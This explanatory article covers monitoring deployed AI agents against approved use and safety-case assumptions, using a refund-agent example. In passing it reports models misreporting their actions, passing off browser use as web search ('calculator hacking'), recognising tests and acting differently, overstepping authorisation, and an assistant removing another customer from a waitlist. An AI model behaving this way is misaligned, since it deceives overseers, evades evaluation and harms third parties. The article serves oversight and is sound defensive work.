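# Anomaly detection for deployed AI agents: comparing live behaviour with approved use and safety-case assumptions

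## Deployed agents, approved use and what counts as an anomaly

Anomaly detection for deployed AI agents means comparing what an agent does in live use with the recorded behaviour its owners relied on when they approved it, and flagging differences too large or too unusual to be explained by chance. Banks have monitored card payments in a similar way for decades. An agent here is a language model that takes actions, and the record of its normal behaviour often goes back only to the trial before its release.

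IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's technology and media regulator, notes that there is no settled definition of an agent. Most definitions include some independent planning and some action over several steps towards a user's goal. For monitoring, a narrower definition is enough, in which an AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a database, a shell or a payment service. A tool call is one request to one tool, made up of the tool's name and its arguments, which are the values the agent passes to the tool. The arguments of a refund call, for example, are an order number, an amount and a payment method. A call's effect is whatever it changes in the world. A refund moves money, while looking up an order changes nothing. A session is one run of the agent on one task, from the initial request to the end.

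Customer service provides the clearest examples. *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test for customer service agents, simulates a shop and an airline. In the shop, the agent can find a customer by email address or by name and postcode, fetch the details of an order, and transfer the conversation to a human. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) points out that such agents produce a sequence of operational actions as well as a conversation. An agent can therefore issue a wrong refund while remaining courteous, and anyone who reads only the conversation will miss the error.

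A monitor is a rule, a classifier or a model that reviews the agent's behaviour and flags some of it. IMDA's examples range from a simple threshold, such as too many repeated calls within a set time, to a second agent that watches the first. Demand for monitors has grown because agents now do more than answer questions. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of "action" tools, which agents use to edit files, run code or execute transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. It also cites an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

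### What an approval covers

An organisation that releases an agent needs a reason to think it safe enough. In safety-critical industries, that reason is often a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. The classic definition, which the paper quotes, limits the claim of safety to "a given application in a given operating environment".

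*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument is valid, such as who has access to the system, which safeguards run and how people will use it. In the paper's sketch of a case for a highly capable general-purpose model, the scope includes an AI assistant that monitors activity and reports suspected violations to staff. It also allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, and the developer must write a new case once that allowance is used up. Conditions like these are safety-case assumptions, meaning statements about the agent, its safeguards or its use that the case relies on and that may become false.

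An approval therefore covers a kind of use, not the agent itself. If a shop gives a model only a tool that reads orders, the worst the model can do to the shop's accounts is misreport them. Adding a tool that pays refunds changes the risk, even though the model is the same. IMDA treats an agent's risk as depending on whether it can write as well as read, whether its actions can be reversed, and what data it can reach. An agent's authority is the set of actions it may take without asking, and it is a property of the deployment.

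Evidence from tests before release has the same limit. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, notes that these tests mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for the dynamics of real use, and that a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. A good test result is therefore evidence about sessions that resemble the tested ones, and we can only guess how far it applies to others.

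*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for a coding agent in a scenario about a firm called RobotCorp. The conclusion is that once RobotCorp has put certain controls in place and the evidence from them meets its objectives, someone could make the case that the agent is safe to deploy, not that it is safe to deploy now. If RobotCorp later let one of the controls lapse, the argument would no longer hold, even though the agent had not changed.

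Lapses of this kind can develop through ordinary steps. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical procurement agent. Its owners review its permissions only once, at the start, and give it broad access to finance, email and contracts. Over time, other agents begin to rely on it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow, gains the agent's privileges and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action they record.

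One complication deserves a mention. Buhl and colleagues note that the stated use of a frontier model will often be very wide, with many users free to do open-ended things. A safety case may well hold for so broad a use, but it gives a monitor little to compare against, since almost any behaviour falls within it. Comparison works best where the approval is narrow and somebody kept records. Those records make up the approved deployment distribution: the recorded pattern of tasks, actions, effects and safeguard activity on which approval rested. An anomaly is a departure from that distribution too large or too unusual to put down to chance. (Assumptions call for a further step, since someone has to turn each one into a measurement before a monitor can watch it.)

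### Broken rules, anomalies, failures and harm

Anomalies often occur together with broken rules, failures and harms, and are easy to mistake for them, but each of the four can occur alone.

A rule violation is an action that a rule forbids. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a retail test case in which a customer returns a $989.70 tablet bought with a gift card and asks for the refund on a Mastercard. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile. The system in the paper has a software gate to intercept calls that break the policy. Without the gate, the refund would go through and break the rule, but nothing else about it need look odd, because customers often ask for refunds to their cards, this customer gets what they wanted, and the shop owed the money anyway.

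This section distinguishes policy breaches from failures because it needs a term for sessions that obey every rule and still get the customer's problem wrong, which are common among service agents. Whether a session counts as a failure depends heavily on the criterion. A benchmark that scores agents against the policy would fail any session that breaches it. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* cites an audit which found that small ambiguities in policy rules or database targets can change the verdict on a session.

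Violating policy can also be an agent's normal behaviour in a given situation, and a detector that looks for unusual behaviour would then miss it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on cases where the fact that makes an action forbidden is hidden from them. The agents violated policy in 95.3% of the risky cases. When the policy was written into the prompt, they still did so in 40.7% (122 of 300), ranging from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. The cases were built to be hard, so these rates should not be expected in ordinary use.

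Behaviour can be anomalous without being wrong or harmful. One example that IMDA lists under atypical behaviour is a delivery agent picking a route twice as long as the median. If a bridge has closed that morning, the long route is correct, breaks no rule and harms nobody, and the parcel still arrives. A monitor would still be right to flag the route, because it has no information about the closure.

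A failure is a session in which the task goes wrong. For example, a customer asks when a parcel will come, and the agent looks up the wrong order, finds nothing useful and gives up. If one in twenty sessions ended that way during the trial, the same rate in live use is not an anomaly. Agents fail some tasks far more often than that, and if an agent never completed a task in testing, a success on that task would be an anomaly. To look for such tasks, *τ-bench* ran each retail task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo.

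Harm is damage to somebody's interests, and it can result from a session with no other fault. In the *LedgerAgent* trace, the agent identifies the customer by name and postcode. A spiteful neighbour who knows both could ask it to cancel the customer's pending order for a heater. The agent would follow the shop's rules, complete the task as requested, and take an action it takes hundreds of times a week, but the customer would be left without a heater in January.

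Real incidents are usually mixed. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a press report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the booking system permitted, and removed another customer from a waiting list in the process. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. The assistant completed its task but broke a rule, and another customer lost their place. Whether the session was also an anomaly would depend on how the assistant usually made bookings.

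The literature does not always distinguish between these categories. *TrajAD* (2026) applies "anomaly" to errors inside a single session, such as invented tool parameters, endless loops and redundant steps, which are mostly failures or could lead to them. IMDA puts the long delivery route in the same category as access to a database outside the agent's remit, although the second is very likely a violation. In a July 2026 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) is more careful and asks for alerts on "anomalous or unauthorised behaviour". The difference matters when building a monitor because a comparison of distributions can find only anomalies. Finding violations requires checking each call against the rules, and finding failures requires checking the outcome. Harm to an outsider may not appear in the agent's records until that person complains.

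### One odd session, or a change across many

Statisticians have long distinguished a single unusual observation from an unusual group of ordinary ones. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) illustrates both with examples from banking. One very large card payment is a point anomaly. A customer who withdraws $500 every day for a week produces a collective anomaly, because a $500 withdrawal is normal for that customer but a week of daily withdrawals is not. According to the survey, some methods that detect point anomalies miss collective anomalies altogether.

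An anomalous agent session might contain sixty order lookups when five tool calls are usual, and a reviewer can read its log to see what happened. No single log shows a change across many sessions. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (2021) classifies a sudden shift in the level of a series as a collective anomaly because no individual point in it is anomalous. Detecting such a shift requires counts from many sessions, which take time to build up.

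Conversely, weekly totals will not reveal a single disastrous session. If an agent makes 10,000 calls in a week, a session of five calls is only 0.05% of them. But an operator who reads only the strangest sessions will miss a slow change in all the others.

Something similar can happen within a single session. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that exceed their authorisation while trying to do a good job, through steps that each seem reasonable but together amount to a violation. For example, an agent might read a little more data than the task needs, or schedule a follow-up for a one-off task.

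### The refund agent

The later comparisons use an invented example in which a shop deploys an agent to handle refund requests. The agent's five tools let it look up an order, read the refund policy, pay a refund, email the customer and ask a human. No refund may exceed $500. The shop approved the agent based on a trial before release of 20,000 sessions, each with five tool calls. In its ninth week of live use, the agent handled 2,000 sessions, also with five tool calls each.

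| | Trial | Week nine |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Tool calls | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Order lookup | 50% (50,000) | 48% (4,800) |
| Policy read | 21% (21,000) | 14% (1,400) |
| Refund | 13% (13,000) | 20% (2,000) |
| Email | 15% (15,000) | 17% (1,700) |
| Ask a human | 1% (1,000) | 1% (100) |
| Mean refund | $45 | $45 |
| Cap on one refund | $500 | $500 |
| Refunds directly after a policy read | 95% (12,350) | 65% (1,300) |

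The agent paid 0.65 refunds per session in the trial and one per session in week nine. It also read the policy less often and paid a much larger share of its refunds without reading the policy in the preceding call.

None of this breaks a rule. In the trial, 650 refunds did not come directly after a policy read, and the shop approved the agent with those on record, so reading the policy first was a regular pattern in the agent's behaviour, not a requirement for each refund. The table also doesn't show failure or harm, since a $45 refund adds the same amount to the same row whether or not the customer was owed it. A reviewer who opened a few sessions from week nine might well find nothing unusual in any of them. If there is an anomaly, it is a collective one. A harmless change in the shop's trade, a fault in the agent or deliberate fraud could have produced these figures.

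## Turning safety-case assumptions into measurements

The fall from 95% to 65% in the week-nine figures is serious if the shop's approval relied on the agent reading the policy before it pays. Otherwise, the fall may be unimportant. The shop has to check its safety case to find out which assumptions the approval relied on.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a tree. The main claim is at the top, smaller claims branch out below it, and evidence supports the claims at the bottom. At each branch, an argument explains why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. For the refund agent, the main claim might be that wrong refunds will cost no more than a stated sum each year. The argument could divide wrong refunds into those that are too large, those sent to the wrong account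 and those the shop did not owe, with a smaller claim about each. A test in which the payment tool rejected every request above $500 would support the claim about refunds that are too large.

Safety cases sometimes leave out the argument linking the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises a published safety case for frontier AI for resting the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" on evidence without explaining why that evidence is enough.

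A safety case relies on assumptions to get from evidence to a claim. The RobotCorp case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* uses "warrants" to state what each step in its arguments depends on and "defeaters" to record what could undo its claims. Suppose reviewers checked the refund agent's trial sessions and found few refunds that the shop did not owe. That result supports a claim about live refunds only if live customers make similar requests and the agent keeps handling them the same way.

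According to Ratiu and colleagues, a safety case can fail because its evidence is weak, because it breaks a claim down incompletely, or because an assumption stops holding. A careful reader could find the first two problems at approval. But an assumption that is true at approval can become false later, so somebody has to keep checking it.

### One assumption, step by step

One assumption is that the agent consults the refund policy before it pays. Nobody can measure this directly, so the shop needs an indicator, such as the share of refunds that the agent pays immediately after reading the policy.

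The data should come from the tools' log, not from the agent's own account of its work. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI decided not to release. In OpenAI's tests, the model was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken.

The threshold takes more thought. A week of 2,000 sessions at the trial's rate contains 1,300 refunds, and chance alone would rarely push the weekly share from 95% to below 93%. A week at 92% would therefore be unusual, but it might not matter for safety. The shop also needs to know how low the share can fall before the claim about wrong refunds fails. Suppose that in the trial 1% of refunds made directly after a policy read were wrong, against 4% of the others. The overall error rate was then 1.15%. If the safety case tolerates 1.3%, the share can fall to 90%,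 and that is the threshold. At week nine's 65%, the error rate would be about 2%. (This calculation assumes that neither the 1% nor the 4% has changed since the trial.)

An indicator also needs a named owner with the power to act on it and a response that the shop has agreed in advance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI, for example, aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing in its monitoring of model training and testing. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if nobody has proved that something is wrong. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

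A shop can respond more slowly. Its refunds manager might have one working day to explain a breach of the 90% threshold. After that, the payment tool would hold any refund the agent requests without first reading the policy until a person approves it. The shop can do this before any customer has lost money, because one of the assumptions supporting the agent's approval has already failed.

### Where safety performance indicators come from

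Ratiu and colleagues credit the term "dynamic safety case" to Denney, Pai and Habli, who proposed in 2015 that a safety case should develop throughout a system's life. The early research left open how to define the monitors, collect data from a running system, connect a bad reading to a particular claim, and respond to it.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, uses safety performance indicators to link measurements to claims in the safety case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a specific claim. For example, a count of hard braking becomes an indicator once somebody decides which claim it bears on and what count would put that claim in doubt.

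UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which record losses and incidents that have already happened, from leading indicators, which give warning of them. A car's fail-safe activating unexpectedly is a leading indicator. For the refund agent, confirmed wrong refunds are a lagging indicator and the policy-read share is a leading one. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also requires manufacturers to record which version of the product each reading came from, and to consider whether a software update calls for new indicators. These practices would also help with an AI agent. If a shop changes the model in week six but pools the readings from all nine weeks, the average may hide the effect of the change.

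The response depends on how much the breach has raised the risk. Ratiu and colleagues list lowering speeds, limiting where the cars may drive and, in an extreme case, grounding the whole fleet.

Under UL 4600, a breached threshold means that the associated claim is false. That rule is too strict for an indicator like the refund one. If the agent reads the policy, looks up the order again and then pays, the indicator counts a miss even though the agent consulted the policy. The shop should therefore treat a breach as a reason to check the assumption. A claim can also be false when no threshold is breached. An agent that reads the policy and then ignores it would keep the refund indicator at 95%.

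Ratiu and colleagues raise eleven objections to their own approach, including that there may be no sufficient set of indicators for a complex system in an open environment, and that a response may come too late. Their remedy is to monitor the indicators themselves. If a loss occurs without warning from a lower-level indicator, the set has a gap. If an indicator breaches again before the team has explained the last breach, the team is overloaded and needs to take emergency measures. If breaches continue after the response, the response is not working. These checks are sensible, but the paper leaves testing them on a real fleet for later work.

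*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes using the same indicators for frontier models. The proposed system would partly automate revising a safety case as new readings arrive, and the paper demonstrates it on a template for a case about offensive cyber capabilities.

### What 2026 added

Habli, one of the three people behind the 2015 proposal, wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments* with Feakins and Morgan in 2026. The paper mainly criticises safety cases for frontier AI for arguing that a system is safe at the moment of deployment, largely because the developer found no problems in testing. Aircraft engineers also rely on decisions made throughout the design, and they keep reviewing an aircraft's safety until it leaves service. The paper's example therefore divides the controls on each hazard into development, deployment and post-deployment. The paper also calls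 for a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or do more to reduce it. For the refund agent, the risk owner would have to decide whether an error rate of 1.3% is acceptable, and the 90% threshold follows from that decision.

The paper also warns against "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision already made. Writing down a threshold before release gives some protection, because anyone who relaxes it after bad results leaves a record of the change.

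AI companies have begun to use the term "safety case". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

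The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover this stage of training and not deployment, but several of the measures would still suit a deployed agent. OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts in storage that nobody can edit afterwards, which protects the data source. It also recommends an alert that calls a person on duty and automatically pauses the run, so the owner and response are set in advance. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public. These are the company's own descriptions of its practice.

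Westover (2026), however, argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under pressure to let development continue, and companies would continue dangerous development with the reviewers' approval. The objection is much weaker for the refund agent, because the payment tool limits each refund to $500 however capable the model is, and the shop can count its losses.

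Article 72 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, under a documented plan, and use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. A 2026 amendment delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The December date applies to listed sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the August date to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. A shop's refund agent would probably fall into neither group.

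### Six assumptions for the refund agent

The table lists six assumptions for the refund agent, each with an indicator, a data source, a threshold, an owner and a response. Escalation means handing a decision to a person. A fallback is the component or mode that takes over when the normal one fails or somebody judges it unsafe. Here, the fallback is a web form that staff process by hand. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real shop would derive its own from its safety case and trial records.

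| Assumption | Indicator | Data source | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task mix: live requests resemble those in the trial | Weekly share of each type of request | Customer messages, sorted by the method used in the trial | Any type at twice its trial share | Head of customer service | Staff handle that type until the shop has tested the agent on it |
| Policy consulted: the agent reads the policy before it pays | Share of refunds directly after a policy read | Tool log | Below 90% in a week | Refunds manager | Hold refunds without a read for approval |
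| Limits on effects: no refund exceeds $500, and total payments stay near the trial level | Refund calls above $500, including rejected ones; refund money per session | Tool log and payment provider's records | One call above $500; more than $35 per session in a week | Finance manager | Review the call; set a daily limit on total refunds |
| Doubtful cases escalated: the agent asks a human when unsure | Share of doubtful cases that the agent escalated | Weekly random sample, judged by staff | Below 80% | Refunds manager | Require approval for the kinds of case it missed |
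| Monitors independent: two monitors rarely miss the same bad refund | Share of planted bad refunds that both monitors pass | Monthly test with planted cases | Above 2% | Security engineer | Replace one monitor; staff check more refunds meanwhile |
| Fallback rarely used: the web form handles few sessions | Share of sessions that end in the form | Session log | Above 3% in a week | Operations manager | Find the cause; add staff or accept fewer sessions |

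In week nine, the policy-read share and refund money per session both breach their thresholds. Refund money per session was $29.25 in the trial and is now $45. The average refund has not changed and no refund has exceeded the cap, so a shop that watched only the size of each refund would have missed the increase. Checking the other four assumptions requires data that tool-call counts don't contain.

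The table should include rejected calls. As thezvi rightly argues about OpenAI's guidelines, an attempt should count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. If the agent tries to pay $900 and the payment tool rejects the call, the payment records will show no violation, but the attempt may still be the first sign of a fault.

The independence of the two monitors is the hardest of the six assumptions to measure. If each monitor misses 10% of bad refunds and their misses are unrelated, about 1% of bad refunds will get past both. The shop cannot check this in live records, because a bad refund that both monitors passed looks like any other refund. It has to plant test cases whose answers it already knows.

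### An event that never occurred in the trial

Suppose that none of the 20,000 trial sessions sent a refund to the wrong account. The true rate need not be zero, but the shop can work out how high it could plausibly be. If each session has a probability *p* of such a refund, and sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none in the whole trial is

(1 − *p*)^20,000

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/20,000, or one session in about 6,700. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This rate is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of trials of this size would produce at least one case.

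At the bound itself, a week of 2,000 sessions would produce 0.3 cases on average. The chance of larger numbers falls quickly.

| Wrong-account refunds in one week | Chance at a rate of 3/20,000 |
|---|---|
| One or more | 26% |
| Two or more | 3.7% |
| Three or more | 0.4% |

One wrong-account refund in week nine would therefore not be a reason to reject the bound, though the shop should still recover the money and find out what happened. Three in one week would be hard to explain by chance. A threshold of two would be more sensitive, but at this rate it would raise at least one false alarm in about 86% of years, compared with 17% for a threshold of three.

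The higher threshold misses many increases in the true rate. If the true rate were twice the bound, three or more cases would occur in only 2.3% of weeks. Even at ten times the bound, the alert would go off in only 58% of weeks. An organisation that wants to detect smaller increases has to add up its counts over many weeks.

The result also depends on whether wrong-account refunds are counted per session or per refund. One can happen only when the agent pays a refund, and the agent now pays more refunds per session. The trial's bound per refund is 3 in 13,000. Week nine had 2,000 refunds, so the chance of three or more cases at that rate is about 1.2%, roughly three times the figure for sessions.

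All this assumes that the trial would have caught any wrong-account refund. If the shop relied on complaints, and only half of the affected customers would have complained, the true bound is twice as high. The shop also needs to decide whether to count only refunds where the agent chose the wrong account, or also those that went astray because the customer database held old details. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that a safety argument begins by drawing a boundary around the system, usually so that it contains the parts the designer controls. If the shop leaves its database outside the boundary, nobody may be responsible for errors caused by old details. Whichever definition the shop chooses, it must use the same one for the trial and the live count.

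### Assumptions that live data cannot test

Live records show only what the agent did, so they can't confirm assumptions about what it could do. Suppose the safety case claims that no customer can talk the agent into paying a refund into a stranger's account. The shop would see nine weeks without such a refund if the claim were true, but also if nobody had tried to get one. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists total inability to cause a catastrophe as one of four kinds of argument a developer might make. This kind needs evidence from people who tried hard to make the system do harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also treats capability claims as a separate type, and data from live operation is only one of the seven families of evidence it describes.

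Safeguards that have never been triggered raise the same problem. If the agent has never asked to pay more than $500, the payment records cannot show whether the cap works, so somebody has to submit a test refund of $501. Records from nine weeks of ordinary trade also cannot show how the agent will behave after a product recall, when thousands of customers ask for refunds on the same day.

Long notes that safety arguments usually concern harm from intended use and leave out adversarial use. A trial with ordinary customers also leaves out attackers, so its 20,000 clean sessions provide almost no evidence of how the agent would respond to a determined fraudster.

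Deliberate tests can check some of these assumptions, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI asks developers in its guidelines to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds at which test recognition blocks further progress. An organisation that buys its model from someone else may be unable to check whether the model recognises tests, so it should trust a clean test result less.

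The shop can at least track how old its test results are and what has changed since. A new model, a rewritten prompt or an additional tool can make a test of the previous version irrelevant. Each claim about what the agent cannot do therefore needs a date for the next test and a list of changes that would require testing sooner.

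## Building the approved deployment distribution

The shop can only compare live sessions with the trial on things it recorded during the trial. It can't recover most of what it didn't log, so it has to decide before the first trial session what to record.

### What to record in each session

The table lists each field for the refund agent, with an example and the system that writes it. A denial means that a permission rule, a classifier or a person blocked a proposed action.

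| Field | Example | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Damaged item | A classifier that reads the customer's message |
| User group | Customer for over a year | Customer database |
| Versions | Model, prompt and tool versions, with the time | Deployment software |
| Tool calls and arguments | Refund: order number, $45, original card | Software that passes calls to the tools |
| Effects | $45 left the shop's account | Payment provider |
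| Denials | Payment tool rejected a $900 refund | Payment tool |
| Escalations | Agent asked a human, who approved the refund | Staff queue |
| Monitor verdicts | One monitor passed the session, the other flagged it | Each monitor |
| Fallbacks | Session ended in the web form | Web form |
| Agent's own account | "Checked the policy and refunded the customer" | The agent |

Only the last row comes from the agent itself. The shop should keep it, because a mismatch between the agent's account and the other logs is a useful warning. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a behaviour called "calculator hacking", which appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. A log of tool names alone would have matched the model's account, since it did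 call the browser. Somebody would have to check the arguments to find out what it did there.

The version field needs a timestamp because a version name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that companies offering models over the internet update them without changing the address or name that customers use. They cite Anthropic's report on three bugs in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4. A customer who had logged the time of each session could later check which sessions fell within the affected period.

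Commercial detectors need much the same data. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that reads logs and traces in OpenTelemetry, an open format for recording what software does. The owner must turn on logging of prompts and responses. The most detailed stage of analysis examines individual tool calls and the history of their parameters. The service analyses the logs separately from the live agent, so it does not slow the agent down.

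The shop also has to log sessions with no refund or denial, because it needs the total number of sessions to calculate how often each occurs per session.

### Where the reference comes from

Tests before release are the cheapest source of reference data and the least like real use. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real conversations at Nubank, a bank whose agent helps customers in Brazil with card deliveries. It uses 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of the agent. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89.0% of the real conversations, but in only 22.4% of the simulated ones. If the bank had used the simulated conversations as its reference, most real customers would have looked terse by comparison.

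The simulation still correctly identified the best and worst of the four versions, though it reversed the order of the middle two. Its failure score for the worst version was 0.556, against 0.437 in real use. Simulated tests can help a developer choose between versions, but they are a poor guide to how often something will happen after release. The simulator also generated the tools' replies itself, so the tests did not cover the real tools or their side effects.

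Models can often tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from a test or a real user. It classified 98.9–100% of the sessions in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. This shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it noticed during the test and changed its behaviour. However, OpenAI reports elsewhere that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. If an agent takes more care whenever it recognises a test, the shop will approve it based on a lower error rate than it will have in real use.

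Replaying past traffic avoids most of these clues, because the requests are real. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the counts with what happened after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse, with 1.7 cases of calculator hacking predicted per 100,000 replies and a real figure of 35.2, about 21 times as high. On average, replay did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but it beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

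Replay is harder for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent's tools depend on the state of the world. If a refund request from March were replayed in June, the order database would show the refund as already paid. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools. They gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a collection of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A judge model mistook the imitation for the real session in 49.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, the figure was 11.6%. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a copy of the order database from the moment of each request.

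A shadow run uses today's requests instead of old ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method for software that controls computer networks. The new system proposes actions, the existing system ignores them and stays in control, and a simulation estimates what the proposals would have done. In the shop, staff would answer the customers while the agent proposed tool calls that nobody carried out, so no customer could lose money. But the agent's session and the real one soon diverge, because the customer replies to what the staff member wrote. A shadow run therefore gives good data on the agent's first call and worse data on each later one. The effects of all these calls can only be estimated, since none are carried out.

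A limited first release involves real customers, tools and effects. Nubank ran its redesigned agent against the old one on live traffic before making it available to customers across Brazil. The refund shop's trial also served ordinary customers. Such a release can still differ from later use if the shop invites only its regular customers, if staff watch the agent more closely than they will later, or if fraudsters have not yet found it. It may also miss seasonal changes, as a spring trial would miss January returns.

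The limited release can also be too small to establish what is normal for rare requests. If 1% of customers are businesses and 5% of their requests concern a late parcel, the shop's 20,000 trial sessions would include only about ten such requests. Despite these problems, the limited release should supply the rates in the reference wherever it can. Tests, replay and shadow runs are more useful for situations that the release did not include or that would be too risky to try on customers.

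### Frozen and rolling references

Once the shop has a reference, it can freeze it or keep updating it. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends collecting data for two to four weeks and then updating the reference on a rolling basis. AWS's reason is that normal behaviour shifts as an agent matures, so a reference frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". Staff will stop reading an alert they receive every morning. AWS suggests weekly updates for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or slower ones for stable agents.

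But a rolling reference can shift along with a slow drift, so that nobody notices it. Suppose that, instead of the week-nine figures, the shop's refund money per session had risen by 2% a week from the trial's $29.25. The table compares each week with the trial (the frozen reference) and with the average of the previous four weeks (the rolling reference).

| Week | Refund money per session | Above the trial | Above the previous four weeks |
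|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $32.29 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | $35.66 | 22% | 5% |
| 26 | $48.95 | 67% | 5% |
| 52 | $81.91 | 180% | 5% |

The shop's threshold of $35 is about 20% above the trial figure, and the drift crosses it in week ten when measured against the frozen reference. With the rolling reference, each week is only 5% above the recent average, even after ten years, so an alert set at 20% above that average would never go off, except for the odd false alarm. By the end of the first year, the agent would be paying out 2.8 times as much per session. A longer window helps only a little, since the gap is just 13% with a twelve-week average.

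Keeping both the rolling and the frozen reference solves the problem. The rolling one is better at detecting a sudden jump, because it allows for gradual changes that the shop already knows about. The frozen one detects small changes that add up. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (2026) similarly recommends measuring drift in models that keep learning after release against both the previous version and a stable reference, while continuing to check performance on historical evaluations.

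AWS is right that the alert from the frozen reference may stay on for months. The shop can stop the alert from repeating every day but should not clear it by moving the reference. The alert means the agent is operating outside the use the shop approved, so the owner has to decide what to do. If the increase has an innocent cause, the owner can approve the new level, record the reason and date, and freeze a new reference. A rolling reference used on its own would change every week without anyone approving the change.

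### A change in the tasks or a change in behaviour

An agent's figures can move because customers have started asking for different things. AWS warns that teams who confuse this with a change in how the agent responds may fix the wrong problem. The two are connected by a simple formula:

overall rate = sum over task types of (share of sessions × rate for that type)

Suppose the shop sorts its requests into three types. In a later month, a courier damages more parcels, but the agent treats each type of request exactly as before.

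| Request type | Share in trial | Share later | Refunds per session, both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged item | 50% | 70% | 0.90 |
| Change of mind | 30% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Late parcel | 20% | 10% | 0.10 |

In the trial, the overall rate was 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.65 refunds per session. Later it is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.76. The overall rate has risen by 17% because the task mix has changed, while the rate for each task type has stayed the same. Retraining the agent would not help, and the shop should talk to the courier. The shift may still matter for the approval, which assumed a task mix like the trial's.

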